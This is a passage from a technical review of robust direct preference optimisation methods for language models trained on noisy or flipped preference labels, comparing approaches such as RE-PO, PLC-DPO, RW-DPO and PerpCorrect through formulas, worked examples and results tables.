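| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.56% | 27.76% | 22.02% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.31% | 27.70% | 23.21% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.20% | 27.04% | 24.06% |

According to the paper's text, DPO-PRO did best on reward-model measures at every noise level. At α = 0.3, however, all three versions scored lower than both DPO and Dr. DPO. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Dr. DPO did best at α = 0 and α = 0.3, and DPO-PRO led only at α = 0.6.

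The advantage at α = 0.6 probably comes from learning less. At that level the labels are wrong more often than right, and every q lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With ρ = 0.1, all of these values fall in the range that DPO-PRO treats as a tie, so the ideal model is the unchanged reference model. Keeping the reference model is better than learning from mostly wrong labels, but it gets no value from them.

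Kim and colleagues also tested the method on a public health task, in which a Llama-3-8B model wrote rules for prioritising calls to mothers. An AI judge compared each pair of rules ten times, which gave a real estimate of q. Without added noise, plain DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO 35.3%. At α = 0.3, plain DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. The experiment needs repeating, because the dataset had only 190 prompts and there is no obvious reason for noise to nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate.

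### Learning a weight for each pair

ROPO, introduced earlier for its proof about random flips, gives less weight to pairs whose labels look uncertain. It alternates between training with these weights and filtering out the pairs that look noisiest. According to Luo and colleagues, the weights are never negative and a budget limits how much data ROPO discards. They say the algorithm is guaranteed to converge, but not to find the reversed pairs.

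Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to choose the weights. They first show that ideal weights would correct for the label noise. In the earlier example, where random flips reduced a 90% preference for A over B to 74%, plain DPO would learn odds of 2.85 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Giving labels for A 3.16 times as much weight as labels for B restores the correct odds. In practice, nobody knows the clean percentage, so the network has to learn a substitute.

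The weighting network takes the pair's DPO margin and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. A response's implicit reward is β times its gain in log-probability over the reference model. Methods like this usually adjust the network by checking whether its weights improve the language model on a small set of trusted labels. Qu and colleagues replace the trusted labels with a consistency test. They translate the prompt from English into Chinese and back, leave the two responses unchanged, and check whether the model still prefers the same response.

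Each training step goes as follows:

1. The network assigns weights to a batch of pairs, and the language model takes a trial step on the weighted DPO loss.
2. On a second batch, the trial model's preferences under the original prompts serve as labels for the translated prompts. Pairs on which it is less than 60% confident drop out.
3. The method finds the direction in which changing the model would most increase its inconsistency. It then moves the model slightly forwards and backwards along that direction and records how each training pair's loss changes.
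4. The network raises the weights of pairs whose training would reduce the inconsistency and lowers the others. The language model then takes its real step with the new weights.

Step 3 estimates the same product of gradients as an influence score, but uses the consistency test instead of a validation set. It needs only two extra evaluations of the training loss, and the team reduces computation further by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

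The experiments used Llama-2-7B. On 800 prompts, GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers with those of a model trained with plain DPO at the same flip rate. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, to account for the many ties.

| Dataset and flip rate | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | −21.9 | +32.9 | +44.4 | +47.6 |
| TL;DR, 30% | −24.4 | +41.4 | +51.8 | +52.6 |
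| TL;DR, 40% | −14.8 | +41.1 | +36.5 | +49.5 |
| HH-RLHF, 20% | −20.8 | +25.3 | +40.1 | +44.9 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | −20.9 | +32.5 | +44.0 | +60.8 |
| HH-RLHF, 40% | −9.3 | +22.1 | +23.6 | +24.0 |

cDPO again lost to plain DPO, and rDPO again beat it. Dr. DPO did better than rDPO in every row except TL;DR at 40%. Learned weights came first throughout, but each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so only the leads on TL;DR at 40% and HH-RLHF at 30% are clear.

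The weights separated flipped from unflipped pairs well on TL;DR at a flip rate of 20%, averaging 0.33 and 0.72 respectively. They barely separated them on HH-RLHF at 40%, where the averages were 0.50 and 0.52. The method still beat plain DPO by 24 points there, so much of its gain must come from something other than identifying the flipped pairs.

A simpler version of the method supports the same conclusion. It skips the network and uses σ(m) as the weight, which gives pairs the same relative influence as Dr. DPO with β′ = 1. Its scores on TL;DR were within 1.3 points of Dr. DPO's, and at a 30% flip rate it matched the learned weights. The network helped most in the two cases where the learned weights clearly beat Dr. DPO.

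Replacing the consistency test with trusted labels made little difference at most flip rates. However, all the flips in these experiments were random. A model that has learned to prefer long answers will probably still prefer them when the prompt is reworded, so the consistency test would not detect that error.

### What a weight cannot do

Non-negative weights can restore the right preference when many similar pairs have independent errors, as in the 90% example. On a single reversed pair, they can at most remove its influence. In the pair about dates, the label favours the wrong answer, 37, and the margin is −1.2. Plain DPO pushes the model towards 37 with a factor of 0.77. With ε = 0.2, cDPO lowers this factor to 0.57, while rDPO raises it to 1.10, so the correct pairs must compensate. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 lowers it to about 0.18, before adjusting for the average weight.

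All four losses therefore still train the model towards the wrong answer to some extent. A learned weight of zero would prevent this, but it would have the same effect as deleting the pair, so the model would learn nothing from the correct answer, 38. To learn from that answer, the model needs a loss that can reverse the update for that pair alone. In Luo and colleagues' language-model test, two methods that can do this averaged about 54%, compared with 45.3% for rDPO, although the team had developed one of the two.

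## Reversing suspect labels during training

A preference pair with reversed labels can teach a model almost as much as a correct one if the error is detected. Several recent methods therefore try to find such pairs and correct their labels during training. They identify suspect pairs using the DPO margin, which the loss already requires, so they need very little extra computation. However, the model that produces these margins is trained on the same labels the margins are used to check.

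### Estimating whether each label is right

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, borrow an idea from research on crowdsourcing, where statisticians estimate the right answers and the reliability of the workers at the same time. Each annotator has a reliability η, the share of their labels that are right. The model's own probability that the chosen response is better is σ(m). Bayes' rule combines the two into the probability that a particular label is right:

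q = ησ(m) / [ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)].

With η = 0.9, q is 0.99 for a pair with m = 2 and 0.55 for a pair with m = −2. RE-PO then trains on q · L(m) + (1 − q) · L(−m), where L is the ordinary DPO loss. After each batch, it moves each annotator's η towards the average q of their labels.

RE-PO reverses labels only for an annotator who is wrong more often than right, although Cao and colleagues write that a low q reverses the training direction. The gradient factor of the loss is q − σ(m), and a positive value pushes the model towards the label. When η is above one half, Bayes' rule makes q larger than σ(m), so the factor stays positive. At m = −2 it is 0.55 − 0.12 = 0.43, compared with 0.88 under plain DPO. At m = −4 it is 0.12, compared with 0.98. A suspect pair therefore loses most of its influence but still pushes the model towards its label.

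Most datasets don't record who labelled each pair, so RE-PO treats all the labels as coming from one annotator. Its gradient then matches that of the exact-likelihood loss described earlier, except that RE-PO estimates the flip rate during training instead of having the developer supply it. The estimate seems to be good, because on copies of UltraFeedback with known amounts of added noise, the learned reliability closely followed the reliability measured against GPT-4o's labels.

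On AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B had a length-controlled win rate of 35.5% with RE-PO, compared with 28.5% with plain DPO. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 44.1% with RE-PO and 40.8% with plain DPO. RE-PO also beat rDPO and Hölder-DPO, a loss that reduces the influence of extreme outliers without needing a known flip rate. Hölder-DPO scored 30.1% with Mistral and 39.3% with Llama.

The gain for Mistral depends on the settings. With a starting reliability of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9, the win rate was only 30.9–31.4%. The main results use the values that gave the highest length-controlled win rate on the same benchmark, so they probably overstate what a developer would get on a new dataset.

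A fairer test of the idea used MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators. With a separate reliability for each annotator, the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama.

### How PLC-DPO decides between clean, flipped and tied

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) allows three explanations for each pair: the label is right (clean), the label is reversed (flip), or the pair contains no useful preference (tie). It weights each explanation and mixes three losses accordingly.

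It starts by standardising the margin:

z = (m − μ)/s,

where μ and s are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the margins in recent batches. This is necessary because margins grow during training, so a fixed cutoff would mean different things at different times. The three weights are then proportional to

- P_clean · exp(z/τ_dir) for clean,
- P_flip · exp(−z/τ_dir) for flip,
- P_tie · exp(−|z|/τ_tie) for tie,

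and scaled to add up to one. The P terms are prior weights, and the two temperatures, τ_dir and τ_tie, control how quickly the weights respond to z.

Suppose z = −2, the priors are equal and both temperatures are 1. The three terms are 0.135, 7.389 and 0.135, so the flip weight is 7.389/7.660 = 0.96 and the other two weights are 0.02 each.

The clean weight multiplies the ordinary loss L(m), and the flip weight multiplies the swapped loss L(−m). The tie weight multiplies log(1 + e^|m|), which is smallest when m = 0 and so pulls the margin towards zero.

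Two safeguards limit the correction. PLC-DPO trains with plain DPO during a warm-up, the first 7% of training in the main experiments, because early margins reveal little. It then gradually raises the strength of the correction, γ, to a maximum of 0.85. A confidence gate also reduces the correction when no explanation stands out:

C = [(largest weight − 1/3)/(2/3)]^κ.

The gate is 0 when the three weights are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. The final loss weights the mixture of three losses by γC and plain DPO by 1 − γC.

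Suppose a pair has m = −0.2, with a running mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so that z = −2, as above. With κ = 1, the gate is 0.95 and the correction has a share of 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.80. The terms that favour the recorded label have a total weight W of 0.22. The gradient factor, W − σ(m) as in RE-PO, is 0.22 − 0.45 = −0.23. PLC-DPO therefore pushes away from the recorded label, whereas plain DPO would push towards it with a factor of 0.55.

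The result is different if the raw margin is also −2. The weights are the same, but σ(m) is only 0.12, so the factor is 0.10 in favour of the label. Since W can't fall below 0.15, PLC-DPO never pushes against a label once m is below −1.73. The model already ranks this pair firmly against its label, and the main effect is to cut the pair's influence from 0.88 to 0.10. PLC-DPO reverses pairs whose margins are low relative to other pairs' but not very negative in absolute terms. Such margins should be common in Cho and colleagues' experiments, which used β = 0.01, so a difference of 20 between the two responses' gains in log-probability gives a margin of only 0.2.

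### PLC-DPO's results

Cho and colleagues trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families on four datasets and tested them on up to seven benchmarks, giving 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. The table shows the average win rate against plain DPO trained on the same data, so 50% means no improvement.

| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar-60k | ORPO-mix-40k | All 57 |
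|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% |
| rDPO | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% |

PLC-DPO has the best average, five points ahead of second-placed rDPO. However, the paper cites work on response length as the source of its rDPO baseline, so this may not be the noise-correction method described earlier. RE-PO did no better than plain DPO here, although it did in its developers' own tests.

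PLC-DPO's lead comes entirely from two datasets, one of which is HH-Golden. On Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, which Cho and colleagues regard as comparatively clean, it was about as good as DPO. This is expected, because repairing labels should help little when few are wrong. But PLC-DPO's advantage was largest on HH-Golden, which should also contain few reversed pairs because it replaces the preferred responses in HH-RLHF with better ones. Something other than repaired labels probably accounts for much of that gain.

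In tests with added noise, discarding or down-weighting suspect pairs worked nearly as well as reversing them. When Cho and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in the two cleaner datasets, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO trained on the same labels rose to 72.3% on Nectar-60k and 69.5% on ORPO-mix-40k. ROPO, which can't reverse a pair, reached 69.3% and 68.7%. With 20% of labels flipped, ROPO tied with PLC-DPO on one dataset and beat it by 1.5 points on the other.

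An experiment that removed one component at a time gives more support to reversal. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method averaged 58.97% against DPO on four benchmarks. Without the flip state it averaged 51.62%, and with reweighting alone 53.42%. Removing the tie state lowered the average only slightly, to 57.56%, but removing the warm-up and gate lowered it to 48.93%, below plain DPO.

Cho and colleagues chose these four benchmarks because the full method showed the clearest trend on them. The choice leaves out MT-Bench and HH-RLHF, where the same model scored only 42.50% and 45.78% against DPO. The worst of the 57 results, 41.2%, was also on MT-Bench.

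On Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts, PLC-DPO trained with 30% of labels flipped won 61.88% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels. ROPO won 56.88%. PLC-DPO's win rate was higher with 20% of labels flipped (71.25%) than with 5% (66.88%), which suggests that the measure is noisy. With only 80 prompts, sampling error alone is over five percentage points.

Most of these figures come from single training runs, with a Skywork reward model as the judge. Cho and colleagues repeated the clean UltraFeedback experiment with three random seeds. PLC-DPO averaged 59.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 66.3% on Vicuna, but the Vicuna scores had a standard deviation of seven points. On UltraFeedback prompts, ROPO did slightly better than PLC-DPO, with 55.8% against 54.8%.

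With Qwen2.5-7B, the default settings averaged 65.7% over three benchmarks in the main results but 58.3% in a later comparison of settings. The paper does not explain the difference.

The gains were smaller when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. It preferred PLC-DPO's answers to DPO's on 61.25% of the Vicuna prompts, while the reward model preferred them on 76.88%. On a subset of 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, Claude's scores were 56.75% for PLC-DPO and 56.50% for ROPO.

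### Does the flip weight find flipped pairs?

Subtracting the running mean creates a problem for PLC-DPO. A pair's standardised margin measures the model's agreement with its label relative to other pairs, so it can be negative even when the model agrees with the label. Suppose the running mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A pair with m = 0.5, where the model agrees with the label, has z = −1. With the simple settings used above, its flip weight is 0.79 and its gradient factor is −0.14, so PLC-DPO would train the model against that label.

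The total flip weight is also a poor estimate of the flip rate. If the standardised margins are spread symmetrically around zero and the priors are equal, the average flip weight equals the average clean weight, even when every label is correct. Cho and colleagues do not give their priors, and their observed averages were less extreme. The average flip weight was still 0.265 when they had flipped only 5% of the labels, and it rose to 0.470 when they had flipped 30%.

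Some of that 0.265 could reflect errors already present in UltraFeedback, since a reward model disagreed with 22.9% of its labels. But the weight mostly fell on the wrong pairs. At a flip rate of 5%, the deliberately flipped pairs had an average flip weight of 0.074, against 0.275 for the untouched pairs. The flipped pairs' average was still slightly lower at 20%, and was higher only at 30%, at 0.554 against 0.434.

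The results of another experiment in the paper look much better. With 20% of the labels flipped, the flipped pairs had an average weight of 0.473 and the untouched ones 0.197. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher weight than a randomly chosen untouched one 73% of the time. The worse results came from flipping what Cho and colleagues call hard pairs. This may explain the difference, which they do not discuss.

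Luo and colleagues checked this independently by running PLC-DPO's released settings on UltraFeedback with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random. The flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of the total correction, exactly what they would get if it were spread at random. Luo and colleagues calculated these shares from the final model after two epochs, so PLC-DPO may have targeted flipped pairs earlier and lost the ability once the model had memorised their labels. Even so, they found no sign of targeting in a run where PLC-DPO clearly beat plain DPO.

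With equal priors, the tie state can never outweigh both of the other states, because its exponent is never positive and the larger of the other two exponents is never negative. Its weight peaks at one third when z = 0, where all three weights are equal, but the confidence gate is zero there, so the pair gets an ordinary DPO update. A larger prior for ties would raise this maximum, but the measured tie weights were low, averaging 0.100 on MultiPref for pairs that most annotators considered ties and 0.081 for pairs on which everyone agreed.

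Centring also makes a real tie look like a flip. If a model has no preference, the margin m is close to zero, so z is negative whenever the average margin is positive. Cho and colleagues created a dataset in which 30% of the pairs had equal ratings and random labels. The average flip weight was 0.194 for these ties and 0.127 for the other pairs. The average tie weight differed less, at 0.094 for the ties and 0.084 for the other pairs.

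PLC-DPO still handled the ties well. Its lead over DPO grew from 8.3 points with no added ties to 18.5 points when 30% were added. Training against a random label may do little harm in a tie, since neither response is better.

### RW-DPO and the price of distrust

RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, gives each pair a single reliability weight w between 0 and 1. The probability of seeing the recorded label is

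wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m).

Setting w = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting w = 0 reverses the label. At w = ½, the probability is one half regardless of how the model scores the two responses, so the pair has no influence. Values between ½ and 1 weaken the pair's influence, and values below ½ push the model against the label.

Without some restraint, the best fit would set w = 0 for every pair that the model contradicts, and every label would simply follow the model. RW-DPO prevents this by charging for distrust. The charge depends on u = −log w, which is zero for a fully trusted pair, and equals

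λu − u²/(2k) for u up to kλ, and kλ²/2 beyond that.

The settings λ and k control how steeply the penalty rises and where it levels off. The penalty rises steeply at first, so mild disagreement leaves w at exactly 1. It then levels off, which means strong disagreement can move w to 0 with a finite penalty.

Luo and colleagues contrast this with R3M, an earlier method that adds a correction to each pair's margin and penalises it at a constant rate, which keeps shrinking even justified corrections. R3M's guarantee also requires the share of wrong labels to approach zero as the dataset grows, which is unrealistic for preference data.

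To update the weights, RW-DPO divides each margin by a robust estimate of the standard deviation, without subtracting the mean. A pair that the model agrees with therefore always keeps w = 1. Writing A = tanh(z/2) for the agreement, and s for the current slope of the charge, max(0, λ + (log w)/k), the new weight when A is negative is

w = min{1, s(1 − A)/[2|A|(1 + s)]}.

If s has reached 0, w becomes 0. In the language-model experiment, λ was 1.34 and k was 3.96, so a weight dropped below 1 only when z was below −0.85.

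For the same pair as before, with m = −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.15, z is −1.33 without centring instead of −2, and A is −0.58. The first update gives w = 0.78, and w settles at 0.76 after repeated updates. The push towards the label then falls from 0.55 to 0.27, whereas PLC-DPO would have reversed it.

RW-DPO could not have reversed any pair in this experiment, because its settings leave even the most strongly contradicted pair with a weight of about 0.54. Luo and colleagues chose these settings because a language model's margins do not separate good labels from bad ones well, and they describe muting as the more cautious response. The experiment therefore tests selective downweighting and provides little evidence about reversal.

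As in the rDPO and cDPO experiments described earlier, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on UltraFeedback for two epochs, with three random seeds at each flip rate. RW-DPO used plain DPO for the first 7% of its updates. The table gives each model's win rate against DPO trained on the original labels and its accuracy at ranking unflipped held-out pairs.

| Method | Win rate, 10% flips | 20% | 30% | Accuracy, 10% flips | 20% | 30% |
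|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 65.5% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 65.6% | 66.0% | 66.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 63.6% | 62.7% | 61.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 64.3% | 63.4% | 61.2% |

Both correction methods beat DPO trained on unflipped labels, even when 30% of their own training labels were flipped. The difference between the two methods is well within the variation across seeds. RW-DPO's correction was better targeted. Depending on the flip rate, 26% to 51% of it applied to flipped pairs, which is 1.7 to 2.6 times the share expected by chance. But RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. Even at a flip rate of 30%, only half of the pairs it flagged were flipped.

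The accuracy figures make it doubtful that better labels explain the win rates. If the two methods had recovered the true preferences, they should have ranked unflipped pairs more accurately than DPO did. Instead, they ranked them less accurately, and their accuracy fell as the flip rate rose. cDPO had the highest accuracy even though it produced the worst answers.

Faster learning may be part of the explanation. After one epoch on unflipped labels, plain DPO won 37.8% of comparisons with its own two-epoch version, while RW-DPO won 48.8% and PLC-DPO 48.5%. Pairs with conflicting preferences slow learning, so down-weighting or reversing the minority speeds it up, whether or not the minority labels are wrong. Training plain DPO for longer, or with a higher learning rate, would test this.

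RW-DPO works as designed in simulations, where the true preferences are known. When Luo and colleagues flipped labels only on pairs with a large true margin (at least 3.5), RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped pairs and 0.8% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flipped pairs but also 15% of the correct ones. In settings that allow full reversal, at least 98% of the reversed labels had been wrong. However, these settings caught only 27% of the flips when the minimum true margin was 1.5, compared with 85% when it was 4.5.

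### What a single label can reveal

Reversed labels get harder to detect as the difference d between the two responses' true rewards shrinks, and Luo and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. An honest annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model still picks the worse response with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), so when a label favours the worse response, there is no way to tell whether someone reversed it or the annotator honestly chose that response.

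Suppose a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed. Even someone who knew d exactly would misjudge it with probability at least

1/(1 + e^|d|).

This is 12% at a true margin of 2, 38% at 0.5 and 45% at 0.2. It falls to 1% at a margin of 4.6. Finding every reversed label in a dataset of n pairs requires every margin to exceed roughly log n. For 60,000 pairs that is 11, and few real pairs are so clear that people would choose the better response more than 99.99% of the time, as they would at that margin.

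Reversed labels are usually in the minority, which lowers the odds that a suspect label is reversed. If a fifth of all labels are reversed, the odds that a label contradicting the true ranking is reversed are ¼ · e^|d|. These odds are better than even only when |d| is above 1.39. Below that, the most accurate policy is to leave every label alone. This catches no reversed labels, but any other rule would on average corrupt more labels than it corrected.

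Reversal is therefore unsuitable for pairs with small true margins. A better loss or a larger model can't help, because the limit applies even when the true margin is known exactly. More labels for the same pair would help, since they show how people are split. With only one label, the sensible choices are to keep it or reduce its influence. RW-DPO can represent a tie as w = ½, but Luo and colleagues prove guarantees only for labels that are fully right or fully reversed, and leave ties for future work.

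The limit applies to judgements about individual labels. RE-PO's estimate of an annotator's reliability averages over many labels, so it can be accurate even when most of those judgements are uncertain. A developer could use the estimate to decide which annotators to trust without judging whether any particular near-tie was labelled correctly.

### When a model corrects its own labels

In practice nobody knows the true margin, so all three methods use the model's margin, which risks reinforcing the model's own errors. If a model has wrongly learned to prefer long answers, a correct label in favour of a short answer will give a negative margin. Reversing that label trains the model to favour long answers even more, which lowers the margin further and makes the label look worse at the next step. Meanwhile, a label that wrongly favours a long answer will look reliable. Correctly labelled hard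 pairs are also at risk of being reversed, since they too have low margins.

The three methods differ in how much harm the loop can do. RE-PO with reliable annotators and RW-DPO with its language-model settings never train against a label, so at worst they ignore a correct one. PLC-DPO can train against a correct label. The share of plain DPO in its loss limits the damage, because the loss pushes every pair back towards its label once the pair's margin falls below −1.73. PLC-DPO also treats the three weights as constants when it computes a gradient, so the model can't lower its loss by changing them within a step. However, the step still changes the margin, which sets the weights the next time the pair is used.

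To test for self-confirmation, Cho and colleagues extended the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training, with 20% of labels flipped. If early mistakes were reinforcing themselves, a later start should have made the flip weights more accurate. Their accuracy barely changed, and the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. Also, only 1.9% of the total correction took place in the first fifth of training. The flip weights predicted fairly well which labels would conflict with a separate reward model's scores. However, that model came from the same source as the judge, so the two could share a bias, such as one towards long answers.

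Luo and colleagues found that RW-DPO's flags became more precise in the second epoch, when the margins were sharper. But if correction starts too late, the model will have memorised the reversed labels, and the margins will no longer reveal them. A correction method therefore has to act after the model has learned the general pattern and before it learns the exceptions. Neither team offers a way to find that point without knowing which labels are wrong.

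These language-model tests also used flips unrelated to the content of the responses, which are the easiest case. Cao and colleagues warn that RE-PO could assign high confidence to wrong labels if the starting model were badly misaligned. They did not see this happen, but they started from instruction-tuned models that already had sensible preferences.

In simulations of systematic errors, where label flips depended on a feature unrelated to quality, RW-DPO reduced the error in the direction of the learned preferences from 0.277 radians with plain DPO to 0.242 at a flip rate of 10%. At 30% the error fell from 0.645 to 0.625, and at 40% no method recovered the right direction. Luo and colleagues also describe a case in which the reversed labels follow a consistent rule. Plain DPO drifts towards that rule, and RW-DPO stays near the rule after starting from the DPO solution.

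FA-DPO addresses systematic errors more directly by using features of each pair to predict the probability that its label was flipped. If annotators favour long answers, it can learn that labels favouring long answers are less reliable. According to Luo and colleagues, it finds the true preferences only if its model of the errors is correct, so the developer has to know roughly what kind of bias to look for. Having an outside judge check the labels before training would also break the loop, but the judge would add its own errors.

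## Relabelling pairs or replacing their responses before training

A developer can also repair the dataset before training on it with ordinary DPO. The labels then don't depend on the model being trained, and the developer can inspect and reuse the repaired dataset. The repair may change only the label or replace a response.

### Flipping labels by perplexity

*Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PerpCorrect, which starts from about 50 pairs with verified labels. It scores each pair by the log-perplexity of the prompt and chosen response together, minus that of the prompt and rejected response. A high score suggests that the label may be wrong, because the chosen response is less predictable than the rejected one.

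An ordinary language model can't separate good labels from bad ones this way. Kong and colleagues tried 14 models on four preference datasets, and the average score was always within about 0.2 of zero. PerpCorrect therefore trains its own scoring model:

1. It trains a surrogate, which begins as a copy of the model to be aligned, on the verified pairs with DPO.
2. The surrogate scores the whole noisy dataset. PerpCorrect fits two bell curves to the scores, one for correct pairs and one for reversed pairs. The curves are mirror images, since swapping a pair's labels only changes the sign of its score. Their relative sizes give an estimate of the flip rate.
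3. The pairs with the most extreme scores join the verified ones, after the labels on the highest-scoring pairs have been swapped, and the surrogate trains again. This set grows by 2% of the dataset each round.
4. PerpCorrect takes the round in which the curves overlap least and swaps the labels on every pair that scores above the point where they cross.

Retraining the surrogate can make swapping much more accurate. Suppose 20% of the labels are reversed, and the curves for correct and reversed labels have means of −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curves cross at 0.69, and swapping every label above that point leaves 11% of the labels wrong. If retraining moves the means to −2 and 2, only about 2% are wrong after the swap.

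The paper's pseudocode swaps the pairs that score below the crossing point, which contradicts the paper's definition of the score. Following the pseudocode literally would reverse most of the correct labels and keep most of the wrong ones.

The score as printed also counts the prompt's tokens, which can hide a reversed label when a response is short. Suppose that, in the pair about dates, the surrogate gives the wrong answer a log-probability of −96 and the correct one −2. If only the responses are counted, the score is 1.07 − 0.50 = 0.57, which suggests a reversed label. But if the prompt has 15 tokens and a log-probability of −45, the score becomes 1.34 − 2.47 = −1.13 and the pair looks correct, because the correct answer is only four tokens long and the prompt makes up most of the text scored with it.

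Kong and colleagues tested PerpCorrect by flipping labels at random. The table gives reward accuracy for phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. The paper defines this measure loosely, but it appears to be the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly. Golden HH is the version of HH-RLHF with improved chosen responses, and OASST1 is a set of conversations written and rated by volunteers.

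| Method | Golden HH, 10% flips | Golden HH, 40% | OASST1, 10% | OASST1, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 93.19% | 54.98% | 66.94% | 52.42% |
| cDPO | 97.21% | 66.72% | 67.30% | 49.21% |
| rDPO | 96.49% | 84.55% | 63.95% | 45.20% |
| PerpCorrect, then DPO | 98.17% | 96.39% | 71.34% | 68.49% |

The Golden HH result is less impressive than it looks because the dataset's chosen and rejected responses come from different sources, so a model may be able to tell them apart by style after a few dozen examples. OASST1 is a harder test, and PerpCorrect still lost only three points as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 40%. The experiments include no model trained on the verified pairs alone, so we can't tell how much the repaired labels added. Ranking accuracy is also an unreliable guide to the quality of a model's answers, as cDPO's results in Luo and colleagues' tests showed.

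Repairing the labels made the choice of loss matter much less. With Llama-2-7B on Golden HH and 40% of the labels flipped, DPO and two related losses, SLiC and IPO, had accuracies of 53–62% when trained on the noisy labels and 95–98% when trained on the repaired ones. Repair also raised rDPO's accuracy by 5.3 points at 40% flips, but lowered it slightly at 10% and 20%.

### Treating doubtful pairs as unlabelled

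PerpCorrect's third step is a form of semi-supervised learning, in which a model trained on a few labelled examples labels the rest. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) base their method, Semi-DPO, on this idea. They tested it only on the image-generating diffusion models Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, so the results may not carry over to language models.

Semi-DPO uses Pick-a-Pic V2, a dataset of 851,293 human-labelled pairs of images. It treats a pair's label as reliable only if five reward models all agree with it, which leaves 176,999 pairs, or 21%. The other 79% are not all mislabelled. Five independent reward models that each agreed with the human label 73% of the time would all agree with it on only 21% of pairs.

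Semi-DPO first trains the generator on the trusted pairs, then labels the others using the generator's own preference margin. The sign of the margin determines which image is labelled as better, and its size measures confidence. Of these new labels, Semi-DPO trains on only the confident ones, and it keeps the trusted pairs in the loss as an anchor.

A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many steps, and Semi-DPO labels each pair separately at different steps. One image may have better composition and the other better texture, so a single label for the pair can be wrong at some steps. A language model has no such steps, so applying the method to one would require a substitute for this part.

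Adding the set-aside pairs raised the average ImageReward score from 0.569 after training on trusted pairs to 0.798 after one round of labelling and 0.816 after two. ImageReward, one of the five reward models, was also used to select the trusted pairs, so it is not an independent measure. The score from MPS, which is not one of the five, rose from 13.04 to 13.51. Some of the gain may come from additional training, since the ablation doesn't include a model trained for longer on the trusted pairs.

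Semi-DPO had mixed results against ordinary DPO for diffusion models. GenEval checks whether an image has the requested objects, colours and positions. Semi-DPO raised the GenEval score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 43.0 to 47.3, but for SDXL only from 58.0 to 58.4. On another test of how well images match their prompts, SDXL did worse with Semi-DPO in four of seven categories.

The closest counterpart for language models is SSPO, which Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) present in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*. It combines a small number of labelled pairs with a large pool of single responses. Lee and colleagues prove that some reward threshold separates good responses from bad ones with high probability, and SSPO uses such a threshold to label the pool. They report that Mistral-7B-Instruct trained with SSPO on 1% of UltraFeedback consistently beat strong baselines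 trained on 10%.

They also tested label noise, but only on a toy problem where the shorter of two words counts as better, which is much simpler than judging two essays. SSPO outperformed the baselines with 10, 50 or 100 labelled pairs and 1,000 unpaired examples, even when they swapped some of the labels.

SSPO is meant for responses that never had a label, but a developer could also split each set-aside pair into two single responses and use the threshold to label each one separately. Both responses could then be labelled good, or both bad, whereas swapping a pair's labels can only change which response is preferred. This could suit near-ties, though it would need testing on real set-aside pairs.

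### Writing new responses for discarded prompts

Sometimes the prompt is the most valuable part of a set-aside pair. *ROPO* gives the example of a prompt meant to reduce a model's bias about occupations, which a filter might remove because someone mislabelled the responses. The filter also removes many pairs with nothing obviously wrong. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels in a dataset of Reddit summaries, about 60% of the pairs in the fifth with the highest ROPO loss had flipped labels, and the other 40% still had their original ones.

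Between rounds of training, ROPO recovers the prompts of discarded pairs without an outside judge. For each discarded pair, the current model writes K new responses. ROPO then pairs each of the two original responses with each new one, always marking the original as better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss among these 2K candidates to the dataset.

Its main assumption, that the original responses are better than the model's, is often false when the originals came from a weak model. By contrast, the fDPO filter described earlier drops a pair when the model can produce a better response than the chosen one. Selecting the pairs with the lowest loss gives some protection, because pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order have a high loss. But it also favours pairs that the model already ranks confidently, from which it usually has little left to learn.

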